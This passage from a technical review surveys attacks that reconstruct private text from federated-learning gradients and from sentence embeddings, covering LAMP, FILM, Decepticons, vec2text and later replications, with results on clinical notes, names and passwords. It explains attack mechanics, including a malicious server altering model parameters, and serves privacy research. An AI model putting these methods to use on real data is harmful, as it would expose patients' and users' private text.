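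Balunović and colleagues assumed that clients do not train the word embeddings, which makes the attack harder because the attacker cannot get the word list from the embedding gradients. The attacker was an honest-but-curious server that saw a single client's gradient and knew the labels and the length of each text. They considered it reasonable to assume this knowledge because the attacker could otherwise try every possible length and, with only two labels and small batches, every combination of labels.

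They attacked 100 texts from each of three collections: CoLA, SST-2 and a set of longer film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The table shows average ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 on the standard pre-trained BERT. TAG had no public code, so they wrote their own version. For LAMP, the table uses the distance that generally worked better at each batch size. For single texts this was the angle between gradients, and for batches of four it was TAG's distance.

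| Texts | Batch size | DLG | TAG | LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, typically 5–9 words | 1 | 0.59 / 0.08 | 0.79 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.52 |
| CoLA | 4 | 0.38 / 0.02 | 0.56 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.22 |
| SST-2, typically 3–13 words | 1 | 0.65 / 0.18 | 0.76 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 4 | 0.43 / 0.07 | 0.61 / 0.12 | 0.70 / 0.33 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, typically 14–27 words | 1 | 0.39 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.04 | 0.65 / 0.16 |
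| Rotten Tomatoes | 4 | 0.21 / 0.01 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.04 |

LAMP mainly improved the recovery of word order. On single CoLA sentences, it recovered somewhat more words than TAG but five times as many adjacent word pairs. On longer reviews in batches of four, it recovered about a third of the words and almost none of their order.

Balunović and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. On CoLA, ROUGE-2 fell from 0.52 to 0.30 without any rearranging, and to 0.27 when LAMP rearranged words but ignored fluency. Rearranging therefore helped only when the language model judged the results. Alternating the two searches also helped, since leaving all the rearranging to the end gave 0.29.

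These experiments also contradicted Deng and colleagues' suggestion that smaller models resist such attacks better. TAG recovered much less from a compressed BERT than from the standard one (ROUGE-1 of 0.44 against 0.79 on CoLA), but LAMP scored 0.94 on the compressed model and 0.90 on the standard one. Fine-tuning BERT on the task before the attack cut TAG's score to 0.40 but only reduced LAMP's to 0.86. LAMP's smaller drop seems to come from its choice of distance and not from its language model, because LAMP with TAG's distance also fell to 0.40. Fine-tuned models tend to have small gradients, and LAMP's distance uses the angle between two gradients, which does not depend on their size.

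### FILM: building sentences from the word list

Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022) returned to the word list in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*. Their attack, FILM, uses this list instead of matching gradients. The attacker intercepts one client's gradient and has the current model. Because that model is a language model, the attacker can use it to put the words in order.

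Their example is a batch of two sentences, "The cat chases the mouse." and "Let sleeping dogs lie." The non-zero embedding rows give the attacker ten entries, including the full stop. The rows for token positions also show how long the longest sentence is.

FILM then builds a sentence with beam search, starting from the capitalised words in the list, here "The" and "Let". At each step, it extends every partial sentence with words from the list, uses the model to estimate how probable each result is, and keeps the most probable few. Keeping about 32 gave the best balance between quality and computation. The list doesn't show how often a word occurs, and beam search tends to repeat itself, so FILM penalises repeated word pairs. This penalty worked nearly as well as knowing the true word counts.

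In the example, the search produces "The mouse chases the cat." FILM then tries to improve the sentence, first by reordering phrases and then by swapping, deleting or inserting single tokens. It scores each version x as follows, with lower scores being better:

S(x) = perplexity(x) + β · ‖∇L(x)‖

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The second term is the size of the gradient that x would produce. β = 1 worked best. A model that has trained on a sentence usually fits it well, so the sentence produces a smaller gradient than an altered version of it. Gupta and colleagues checked this on five training sentences, each with thirty altered versions.

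Neither term compares the guess with the client's gradient. After the first step, the attacker uses only the word list and the maximum length from that gradient, so the word order depends entirely on the probabilities the model assigns. FILM can therefore arrange the right words into a fluent sentence that the client never wrote, and its score won't reveal the error. The attacks that achieved exact recovery in 2024 do test their guesses against the gradient.

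FILM also depends completely on the word list, which is why Gupta and colleagues proposed freezing the word embeddings as a defence. They report recovering lists from GPT-2 with no missing or false entries. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that GPT-2's tied embeddings obscure the list, because nearly every row of the combined gradient should be non-zero. Their result suggests that they read the gradient of the input lookup separately from that of the output layer. An attacker who sees only the combined gradient would start from a much worse list.

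### One sentence from a batch of 128

Gupta and colleagues tested FILM on the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on either Wikipedia sentences (WikiText-103) or Enron emails. The table gives averages over 20 batches, with the best single result in brackets. The last column is named-entity recall, which here counts only perfect matches.

| Texts | Batch size | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Named entities |
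|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 1 | 0.74 (1.00) | 0.44 (1.00) | 0.54 (1.00) | 0.28 (1.00) |
| WikiText-103 | 16 | 0.38 (0.61) | 0.16 (0.44) | 0.27 (0.47) | 0.26 (1.00) |
| WikiText-103 | 128 | 0.37 (0.50) | 0.14 (0.24) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.28 (0.50) |
| Enron | 1 | 0.73 (1.00) | 0.45 (1.00) | 0.61 (1.00) | 0.34 (1.00) |
| Enron | 16 | 0.41 (0.81) | 0.20 (0.74) | 0.31 (0.81) | 0.40 (1.00) |
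| Enron | 128 | 0.37 (0.72) | 0.19 (0.68) | 0.29 (0.72) | 0.38 (1.00) |

Gupta and colleagues describe recovery from single sentences as near-perfect, with all four scores close to 1, but only the best cases reach that level, not the averages. The choice of sentences also helped the attack, because they kept only those with fewer than 40 tokens and a perplexity below 50 under the original GPT-2, which excludes text that GPT-2 predicts poorly. Clinical notes full of abbreviations might not have passed this filter.

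FILM was still much better than its predecessors in this setting. On single Wikipedia sentences, DLG scored 0.03 on ROUGE-1 and TAG scored 0.39. DLG succeeded only when Gupta and colleagues started it from a sentence that differed from the original by one or two words. With batches of four, FILM scored 0.48 and TAG scored 0.13.

Each score for a large batch describes only one recovered sentence. The scores hardly fell between batches of 16 and 128 sentences, possibly because a larger batch contains more originals that a plausible guess might resemble. Gupta and colleagues partly checked this by repeating the beam search without the word list. The list clearly helped with small batches, but with larger ones it mainly helped recover names.

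Even the best results mixed true and invented details. Two of them were reconstructions of the same Enron sentence about the dismissal of the company's finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Both correctly included his name and the official inquiry into his partnerships. But the cost to the company was $35 million in the reconstruction from a batch of 16 and more than $1 billion in the one from a batch of 128, so at least one figure was wrong.

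To recover more of a batch, FILM repeats the search and penalises word pairs it has already produced. Gupta and colleagues tested this on batches of 16 Wikipedia sentences, counting a sentence as recovered if a guess scored above 0.25 on ROUGE-L. On average, one search recovered 3% of the batch, ten recovered 19%, and a hundred recovered 34%, or about five sentences. But the share of guesses that passed the threshold fell from 50% with one search to 7% with a hundred, and Gupta and colleagues left open how an attacker could tell the passable guesses from the poor ones.

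The threshold was also lenient. One original sentence described a man's death in a plane crash on 29 March 1959, on the way to Bangui. The guess described someone called Fox being killed in a plane crash on the way to Guadalcanal in 2015. It shares ten words with the original in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L of about 0.42, but the date and the destination are wrong.

### How much FILM relied on memorised text

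FILM worked better on a model that had already trained on the private sentences. Gupta and colleagues attacked single Wikipedia sentences at different points in training, and the average ROUGE-L rose from 0.41 before any fine-tuning to 0.53 afterwards. At 16 sentences per batch, a full run of 90,000 steps would go through the 200,000 sentences about seven times.

The effect is clearer in one of their examples, a sentence about how a stingray looks for food "both at night and during the day". The attack on the original GPT-2 recovered the words "short-tail stingray", followed by a jumble of "night" and "day". After the model had trained for 10,000 steps, the attack recovered the fact that the stingray forages for food at night, and after 40,000 it recovered the sentence exactly.

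However, fine-tuning could have helped either because the model memorised the sentence or because it learned how Wikipedia sentences are usually written. Attacking similar sentences that the model had never seen would help to separate these explanations. Recovery was about equally good whether the model trained on 5,000 sentences or 200,000, which doesn't fit memorisation especially well, since a small collection should be easier to memorise.

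Since the attack scored 0.41 before fine-tuning, much of the average result came from general knowledge of English and the word list. Gupta and colleagues note that GPT-2's original training data did not include Wikipedia, so the model had probably not been trained on these sentences. But a ROUGE-L of 0.41 usually means that the attack recovered only fragments. To recover readable sentences, the attacker generally had to wait until the model had trained on them, which an eavesdropper can do if the same client takes part in many rounds.

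Shrikanth and colleagues later ran FILM on models without any private fine-tuning, and it recovered no sentence exactly. They say FILM relies heavily on memorisation. But their test was also harder because it combined gradients from at least four clients and 32 texts, so it does not show how much of the failure was due to the missing memorisation.

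## First attacks on sentence embeddings, 2020–2023: from loose words to whole texts

A sentence embedding is much smaller than a gradient, and no part of it corresponds to a particular word, so it seemed plausible that an embedding keeps a text's meaning but discards its wording.

### Why vectors seemed safe

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, found it understandable that people thought embeddings were safer than text, since each is "simply a vector of real numbers". In the same year, Pan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, imagined an outside company offering to build a hospital a system that directs patients to the right department, and asking only for embeddings of the patients' symptom descriptions. The hospital may well agree, especially if it hears that the vectors come from a neural network too complicated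 to interpret. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, reported that people still often viewed embeddings as secure and private.

One of Pan and colleagues' own experiments seemed to support it. They trained a standard decoder, a small recurrent network, to reconstruct medical descriptions from their embeddings. During training, the network received the correct previous words at every step and learned to reproduce the training sentences almost perfectly. But when it had to write a sentence without those words, it repeated a random word.

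### Asking a vector one question at a time

Pan and colleagues had much more success by asking narrower questions. Their attacker gathers or generates texts, labels each with the answer to one question, embeds them, and trains a classifier to predict the answer from the vector. The attacker then applies this classifier to the stolen vectors.

For the medical descriptions, the classifiers predicted whether a text contained a particular word for a body part, such as "leg" or "chest". On BERT embeddings, they averaged 99.8% accuracy over ten words if the attacker could train on similar descriptions. Without any such descriptions, accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

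Pan and colleagues also recovered birth dates from embedded Chinese identity numbers. These numbers have a fixed format, so the attacker could generate as many training examples as needed and train separate classifiers for the year, month and day. The attack recovered the complete date for 48.8% of 1,000 numbers embedded with Transformer-XL, but for only 6.1% of those embedded with RoBERTa. The researchers put the rate for random guessing at 0.01%.

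An attacker can test an embedding for many words by training a classifier for each one. The researchers trained classifiers for 50 medical words and applied them all to the description of an operation to remove a malignant growth from the trunk, arms or legs. The ten most probable words included "arm", "trunk", "malignant" and "removal". For a description of ultraviolet treatment, the list included "radiation" but not "ultraviolet", because the method can find only words the attacker has chosen to test for, and "ultraviolet" was not among the 50.

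### Recovering an unordered set of words

Song and Raghunathan attacked the embeddings of 100,000 sentences from books. They searched the whole vocabulary to try to identify which words each sentence contained, but not their order.

Their white-box attacker has the embedding model's parameters. It looks for a text x̂ whose embedding Φ(x̂) is as close as possible to the stolen embedding Φ(x\*):

minimise ‖Φ(x̂) − Φ(x\*)‖²

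As in gradient matching, the attacker searches over continuous values, representing each position as a weighted mixture of all the word vectors in the vocabulary and gradually adjusting the weights. The attack reached an F1 score of 56.7% on a recurrent embedding model but only 0.9% on BERT, which has twelve layers. Song and Raghunathan suggest that the higher layers are more abstract, so the search finds related words instead of the right ones.

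They got around this by first estimating what the text looked like before it passed through the layers. The attacker embeds its own sentences and trains a linear map M that predicts, from a sentence's final embedding, the average of its word vectors. It then looks for a small number of words that would produce the predicted average:

minimise ‖Vᵀz − M(Φ(x\*))‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with no negative values in z

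V is the table of word vectors, and z holds one weight for each word in the vocabulary. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, and the guess is the set of words whose weights stay above a small threshold. On BERT, this method raised F1 to 49.7%. It can't recover word order, because the word vectors in "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" have the same average.

The black-box attacker trains an inversion model on texts paired with their vectors. Song and Raghunathan tried two designs. The first predicts separately for each vocabulary word whether the text contains it. The second predicts one word at a time, based partly on the words it has already predicted. The table shows precision and recall in percent.

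| Embedding model | White-box, using estimated averages | Black-box, each word separately | Black-box, one word after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 63.7 / 56.7 | 90.5 / 39.4 | 61.7 / 64.4 |
| Three-layer transformer | 65.3 / 60.4 | 81.2 / 26.1 | 53.6 / 55.7 |
| BERT | 50.3 / 49.2 | 89.7 / 36.8 | 60.2 / 59.3 |
| ALBERT | 70.9 / 55.5 | 95.9 / 48.7 | 76.8 / 72.1 |

Deciding on each word separately produced few false words but missed more than half of the true ones. Predicting one word after another gave a better balance and a higher F1 than the white-box attack on three of the four models, despite needing less access. The attacker also didn't need text from the same source. Training on Wikipedia sentences instead of sentences from books lowered F1 on ALBERT only from 74.3% to 72.3%, although the Wikipedia set had four times as many sentences.

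Song and Raghunathan left the recovery of exact sentences as an open problem and suggested that language models might help.

### Feeding the vector to a language model

Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, took up this idea. Their attack puts the stolen embedding where a language model's first token embedding would normally go, after a linear layer has changed its length if necessary. The language model, a GPT-2, then writes the text one token after another. The attacker trains it on pairs of texts and embeddings by minimising:

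loss = −Σ log Pr(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here f(x) is the embedding of the text x, and wᵢ is its token at position i. Each token's probability depends on the embedding and the tokens before it, so the attack can recover word order and repeated words.

Li and colleagues attacked five embedding models, using short chat messages and sentences based on Wikipedia. For comparison, they reimplemented both of Song and Raghunathan's black-box attacks. On the chat messages, the older attacks recovered less than 1% of the named entities, while the new attack recovered 28% to 56%. The older attacks mostly predicted common words such as "the" and "to", which in one case made up 99.9% of their output, compared with 61% of the actual messages. Tragoudaras and colleagues later found a similar gap when they re-examined the attack.

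Li and colleagues also checked how much a language model could guess without the embedding. They trained a larger GPT-2 on the same chats and gave it the first token of each message along with the whole conversation up to that point. It recovered 23% of the words, while the attack recovered 60% to 72%, so most of what the attack recovered came from the embeddings.

The attack was weaker on Wikipedia sentences, where it recovered only 15% to 18% of named entities. In ten attempts to reconstruct a question about the population of Fresno, it mostly produced a question about the population of "the city", and it missed the name seven times.

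It isn't clear why this decoder worked when Pan and colleagues' had failed. GPT-2 can refer back to the embedding at every step, while a recurrent network receives it only at the start and may lose it as the sentence goes on. But the two experiments also used different embeddings and texts, and neither paper compares the decoders directly.

Larger decoders can do better if they have enough training data. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of different sizes on three amounts of Wikipedia text. With the most data, the largest model scored 0.64 on ROUGE-1 and the smallest 0.55. With the least data, the largest scored 0.30 and the smallest 0.33.

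### vec2text: guess, embed, compare and correct

Li and colleagues' decoder writes one guess and stops. The vec2text attack, from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, embeds its guess, compares the result with the stolen vector and tries again. It looks for the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the stolen embedding e:

x̂ = the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e)

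Here φ is the embedding model. There are far too many possible texts to try them all, and with black-box access the attacker can't calculate which small changes would bring a guess closer. Instead, it trains one model to make a first guess and another to correct guesses. Both start from T5, a language model that reads one sequence and writes another. The attack then works as follows:

1. The first model reads e and writes a guess.
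2. The attacker submits this guess to the embedding model and receives its embedding, ê.
3. The corrector reads e, ê, the difference e − ê, and the tokens of the guess. It writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the experiments.

T5 expects a sequence of token vectors, so a small network expands each of the three embeddings into 16 vectors of the right length:

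EmbToSeq(e) = W₂ σ(W₁ e)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices that the network learns, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each of the three embeddings has its own network of this kind, so for a guess of 32 tokens, the corrector's input is 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 vectors.

To train the corrector, the attacker runs the first model on the attacker's own texts, embeds the guesses, and trains the corrector to produce the original text from each guess. Training covers only a single correction, but the corrector can improve the same text repeatedly.

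One guess may lead to a dead end, so the strongest version of the attack keeps several at once. In this sequence-level beam search, the attacker generates b corrections of each of b guesses, embeds all b² results, and keeps the b closest to e. The researchers tried values of b up to 8. With b = 8, each round checks up to 64 candidates, so inverting one vector over 50 rounds could require about 3,200 queries.

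The worked example is a sentence from a Wikipedia article about the glass artist Nabo Gass. The name was right from the start, and the table shows how three other details changed.

| Round | Cosine with e | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first guess) | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist |
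| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |

The third guess's only error was a missing comma. The second had the wrong day and birthplace, but its cosine also rounds to 0.99, so an attacker can't rely on a high cosine to confirm the details. The paper argues that a cosine of exactly 1 does confirm the text, because different texts almost never have identical embeddings.

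### How much vec2text recovered

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* tested the attack on GTR, an openly available embedding model, and on OpenAI's commercial model text-embedding-ada-002. The GTR attack trained on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens. The two ada-002 attacks trained on passages from MS MARCO, a web-search dataset, one with a limit of 32 tokens and the other with a limit of 128. The table's test texts come from the same collections as the training texts. Each cell gives the exact match percentage, followed by BLEU out of 100.

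| Stage of the attack | GTR, 32 tokens | ada-002, up to 32 tokens | ada-002, up to 128 tokens (average 81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.0 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 26.2 | 0.6 / 17.0 |
| 1 correction | 0.0 / 50.7 | 5.2 / 44.1 | 1.4 / 29.9 |
| 20 corrections | 40.2 / 83.9 | 15.0 / 61.9 | 3.2 / 43.1 |
| 50 corrections | 40.6 / 85.4 | 14.8 / 62.3 | 3.4 / 44.4 |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0 / 97.3 | 60.9 / 83.4 | 8.0 / 55.0 |

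The older attacks recovered none of the GTR passages exactly. Song and Raghunathan's word sets had a token F1 of 51%. Li and colleagues' decoder had a token F1 of 47% and a BLEU score of 1.0.

Without beam search, the attack stopped improving after about 20 corrections. Adding beam search more than doubled exact matches in every column of the results table. This gain did not come simply from trying more guesses, because when the researchers had the first model write many guesses and picked the one with the closest embedding, only 1% were exact. The corrections also depend on embedding each new guess. In a test without beam search, a corrector that never saw these embeddings got 4.2% of 32-token passages exactly right after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the full version. The starting point made little difference. After 20 corrections, the attack recovered 50.0% of passages when it started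 from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the first model's guess.

Length mattered much more. On the longer ada-002 texts, the attack still found most of the words (a token F1 of 84%) but recovered only 8% of the texts exactly. The researchers didn't test texts longer than 128 tokens, although popular embedding models accept thousands. Text from other sources showed the same pattern. The attack recovered 66% of Quora questions exactly, but these average only 16 tokens. On news articles of 128 tokens, its BLEU score was 14.5.

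The attack also needed little money or computing time. At 2023 prices, embedding five million texts of 70 tokens each with ada-002 cost about $35, and the slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors.

### Names in clinical notes

The researchers then tried the attack on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital notes. The original release contains no real names, so they used a version in which other researchers had inserted fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens, kept only those with at least one name, and embedded them with GTR.

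The attack recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names, but only 26% of the notes exactly. The first guess alone had recovered 11% of full names. Errors were more common in specific medical terms, such as "hypoxic", than in general ones, such as "transferred". In one note the attack changed the surname "Arntson" to "Arpson" but correctly recovered that the infant was still intubated.

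Counting only exact matches would have badly understated the harm here. But the test shows only that names can be recovered from embeddings of about two lines of text. A hospital might embed a whole page as one vector, and the main experiment's results on longer texts suggest that such a vector would be harder to invert.

### What a replication confirmed

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) tried to reproduce these results with the inversion models the original researchers had released. The main GTR result held, with 94.0% exact matches compared with the original 92.0%. The result on longer ada-002 texts also held, at 8.1% compared with 8.0%.

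The replicators couldn't check the 60.9% figure for short ada-002 texts because the original researchers never released their 32-token inverter. The 128-token inverter, used instead, recovered only 4.8%. The original figure therefore lacks independent support, though this result doesn't refute it.

It also shows that an inverter can fail on shorter texts than it was trained for. In a further test on MS MARCO passages of various lengths, each inverter did best near the length it was trained on. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the 128-token inverter had a BLEU score of 95.1 on Quora questions, which are even shorter than the 32-token passages on which it scored 43.4. One possible reason is that the questions are complete, while the passages are cut off partway. An inverter trained mostly on complete passages may handle such fragments poorly.

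Results on text from other sources were less consistent, close to the original on some collections and much lower on others. On a set of biomedical texts, for example, BLEU was 8.6, compared with 22.8 in the original. The replication suggests that the original researchers may have used several versions of the inverter, and notes that some of their tests used as few as 90 texts. It also found that, for a fixed running time, more corrections usually helped more than a wider beam search. Noise and quantisation were tested as defences.

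### Passwords

Passwords are harder to recover in one respect, because a language model can't guess them from the meaning of the surrounding words. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* took 3,000 passwords from a 2015 leak, split equally among three levels of strength, and embedded each one on its own. The ada-002 inverter, which had not been trained specifically on passwords, recovered 36% of the easy ones exactly, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Easy passwords were often a name or word followed by one or two digits. Hard ones averaged 11 tokens, and some were random strings.

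The GTR inverter recovered none of the passwords exactly, although its token F1 on easy passwords was about the same, at 37%. The replication gives the smaller training set as a possible reason but does not settle the question. The inverter had also trained only on 32-token passages, so it may have found parts of the passwords and added extra text around them.

These results show that embeddings can preserve strings with no clear meaning. They are weaker evidence that embeddings preserve a password in the middle of a longer message, which is probably how passwords more often end up in a vector database.

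### Newer commercial embeddings

Elaasar and Lopes later applied vec2text to GTR and two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They trained a new inverter for each model on about 8.8 million MS MARCO passages. For text-embedding-3-small, training took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. They then attacked 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long (roughly a dozen words). The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

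| Texts | GTR | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General prompts | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrases of the general prompts | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The attack recovered more from both commercial models than from GTR in every category. Sampling 800 texts gives the 47.4% figure a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap on health-related prompts. Differences between training runs might explain part of the gap, since Elaasar and Lopes trained each inverter only once.

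Vector length may not explain the gap, even though text-embedding-3-small produces the longest vectors and GTR the shortest. The models differ in many other ways, and on paraphrased prompts GTR had a higher BLEU score than mistral-embed (24.4 compared with 13.8) despite its shorter vectors. Testing one model at several vector lengths would be a better test of whether length matters.

GTR's 14.8% is far below the 92% of 2023, but the two attacks were very different. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and did not use beam search, which had accounted for more than half of the exact matches in the original test. Their inverter had also trained on longer passages from a different source. A more persistent attacker might recover considerably more from the commercial models as well, and Elaasar and Lopes say their figures are not an upper limit.

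The health-related prompts were also unusually easy to reconstruct. They came from a public collection of instructions to chatbots, selected by words such as "patient" and "symptom", and many may begin with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of". The inverter could produce such a phrase from patterns learned in training, with less help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how well it would do with no vector or with the wrong one. They also didn't count recovered names or numbers, so their results don't show whether newer embeddings expose patients' names as readily as GTR did in the clinical notes.

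## Attackers who alter the shared model, 2021–2026

Word-list attacks, TAG, LAMP and FILM all worked with an unmodified model. A server that can alter the model can recover far more text, because it can choose parameters that keep each token's contribution to the gradient separate. A malicious client has less control, but it can push the shared model to memorise another client's text.

### Why an ordinary gradient blends its inputs

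Most of a transformer's layers are linear layers, which apply the same weights to every token in a batch. One row of such a layer computes w · x + b for an input vector x. If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to that result, then:

gradient of w = Σ δ · x, and gradient of b = Σ δ, each summed over all tokens

Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x exactly when there is a single token, but gives a weighted average of 500 vectors when there are 500 tokens. A server that only observes the gradients has to work out which text could have produced that average, while a malicious server can alter the model so that different rows respond to different tokens.

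Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed an attack of this kind in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021). Fowl, Geiping and colleagues wrote in *Decepticons* (2022) that the earlier paper's text model was a toy two-layer network and that its method does not carry over to modern language models. They attacked transformers instead, and changed only the parameters. They assumed that the clients' software checks the model's architecture but loads whatever parameters the server sends.

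### How Decepticons separates the tokens

The server gives every row of a linear layer the same weights, m, but a different bias, so each row responds only to tokens for which m · x exceeds its own threshold. The server also sets the next layer so that a token has the same slope δ in every row that responds to it. Subtracting one row's gradient from its neighbour's therefore leaves only the contributions of tokens for which m · x lies between the two thresholds.

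Suppose a note contains "fever", with the vector (1, 3), and "cough", with the vector (4, 2). The weights m select the first number in each vector, so the measurement is 1 for "fever" and 4 for "cough". Their slopes are 0.2 and 0.5, respectively.

| Row | Responds to | Gradient of w | Gradient of b | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, threshold 0 | Both tokens | (2.2, 1.6) | 0.7 | (3.1, 2.3), a blend |
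| Row 2, threshold 2 | "cough" | (2.0, 1.0) | 0.5 | (4, 2), "cough" |
| Row 1 minus row 2 | "fever" | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 | (1, 3), "fever" |

Two tokens that fall between the same pair of thresholds would still blend. The server reduces these collisions by using the linear layers of every transformer block and by spacing the thresholds so that each gap should contain about the same number of tokens. It can work out the spacing from public text. Fowl and colleagues found that measurements on Wikipedia closely matched those on Shakespeare.

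Each recovered vector combines a token with its position in the text. The server knows the model's position vectors, so it subtracts the best match and compares the remainder with the word list from the embedding gradient. Fowl and colleagues also estimated how often each word occurred, because more frequent words generally have larger gradients. They did this even for GPT-2, whose tied embeddings fill every row of the embedding gradient. By keeping only unusually large rows, they identified 13,824 tokens with 93.1% accuracy. Shrikanth and colleagues' later list from GPT-2 was much less precise, but they set their cut-off to miss as few tokens as possible.

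With several sentences in a batch, the server would still have several first words, several second words and so on, without knowing which belong to the same sentence. Fowl and colleagues solved this by altering the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, so that every token copies part of the vector of the first token in its sentence. The server uses the copied part as a label and groups tokens whose labels match. Sentences that begin with the same word would presumably get the same label and be harder to separate.

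### How much Decepticons recovered

Fowl and colleagues tested the attack on Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a different user's data. They counted a token as correct only if it was in the right position, a much stricter rule than token F1.

| Text in the update | Tokens in the right position |
|---|---|
| One sequence of 512 tokens, GPT-2 | 93% |
| One sequence of more than 1,000 tokens, GPT-2 | Over 90% |
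| One article of about 6,000 tokens, split into several sequences, GPT-2 | 84% |
| 32-token sequences from more than 100 users | Over 50% |

When TAG was run on a small three-layer transformer for comparison, its accuracy fell below 20% on all but the shortest sequences and approached zero as sequences grew longer, while Decepticons remained accurate beyond 1,000 tokens. The gap between malicious and honest-but-curious attackers has since narrowed. In 2026, Shrikanth and colleagues exactly recovered up to 80.2% of other clients' sentences while acting as a client that only watched.

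An accuracy of 84% means that about one token in six is wrong. In the 6,000-token example, many of the errors are words from elsewhere in the article, so a reader can follow most sentences but might not notice if one name had replaced another. An accuracy of over 50% across 100 users is less useful because almost all the words are recovered but many are out of place.

The experimental conditions also favoured the attack. The server had switched off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the model. With dropout on, accuracy on 512-token sequences fell from 93% to 81%. Clients also returned a single gradient, as in FedSGD. Fowl and colleagues argue that a server could get the same result under FedAvg by choosing the clients' learning rate maliciously. They point out that one deployed keyboard-prediction system averaged 400 four-word sentences per update, which is within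 the attack's range.

### Singling out chosen sentences

Decepticons targets all of the text, so its accuracy falls as more tokens share the same rows. Chu, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning*, argue that an attacker usually wants only a small part of the data, such as sentences containing "my credit card number is". In their attack, the server alters the parameters so that the transformer picks out sentences containing a chosen phrase and writes them into the gradient.

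In Decepticons, every additional user adds tokens that can collide with the victim's. If the model instead filters out sentences that lack a chosen phrase, additional users add little to the part of the gradient that the attacker reads. Chu and colleagues report that this attack remains effective even when the server sees only an extremely large combined update. However, the attacker must know what to look for, and would not recover a rare diagnosis from a sentence without the chosen phrase.

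### Radiology reports and the choice of tokenizer

In July 2026, Parampottupadam and colleagues used the threshold method on medical text. They simulated six hospitals that jointly trained a three-layer transformer. The server added a module with 1,000 thresholds before distributing the model, then read each hospital's gradient separately. The data came from 98,206 discharge summaries, 368,751 diagnostic reports and 1,500 chest X-ray reports, cut into 32-token pieces. Each batch held 64, 128 or 256 pieces.

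Researchers compared the tokenizers of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and RadBERT, a radiology model, to see whether the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, affects how much text leaks. RadBERT's tokenizer keeps "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) as one token, while GPT-2's splits it into several, all of which the attacker must recover in the right order. A medical tokenizer might therefore leak more medical terms.

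The table shows the results for discharge summaries, with each pair of figures covering batches of 64 and 256. The researchers later repeated the experiment to run statistical tests, and the table includes exact matches from both runs.

| Tokenizer | Exact sentences, original run | Sentence BLEU, original run | Exact sentences, repeat run | Clinical terms recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.1% / 37.3% | 0.44 / 0.33 | 64.7% / 27.3% | 12.5% |
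| RadBERT | 42.3% / 37.2% | 0.48 / 0.35 | 70.0% / 28.5% | 18.1% |
| LLaMA-2 | 39.4% / 34.3% | 0.39 / 0.30 | 67.5% / 27.5% | 9.4% |

Across all three collections, the original run recovered between 30.6% and 43.5% of sentences exactly. Leakage was substantial in both runs and declined with larger batches, but the amount differed between them. Parampottupadam and colleagues base their conclusions on the original run and use the repeat run only for the tests.

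The original scores are also hard to reconcile. With GPT-2's tokenizer and batches of 256, the average ROUGE-L was 0.32, although 37.3% of sentences were reported as recovered exactly. An exact recovery has a ROUGE-L of 1, so the average would be at least 0.373 if both scores covered the same sentences. The repeat run does not have this problem.

The evidence about tokenizers is weaker still. In the repeat run, only one of 27 comparisons between tokenizers was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. In that comparison, on chest X-ray reports, GPT-2's tokenizer leaked more than RadBERT's. Parampottupadam and colleagues point out that five runs per setting were too few to detect small differences. The attack did recover the most clinical terms with RadBERT's tokenizer, but that result comes from one sample of 100 reconstructed summaries. It's plausible that medical tokenizers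 leak more, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

The results also describe a worst case, as the researchers acknowledge. The hospitals used no defences and did not check the model they received.

### Would clients notice an altered model?

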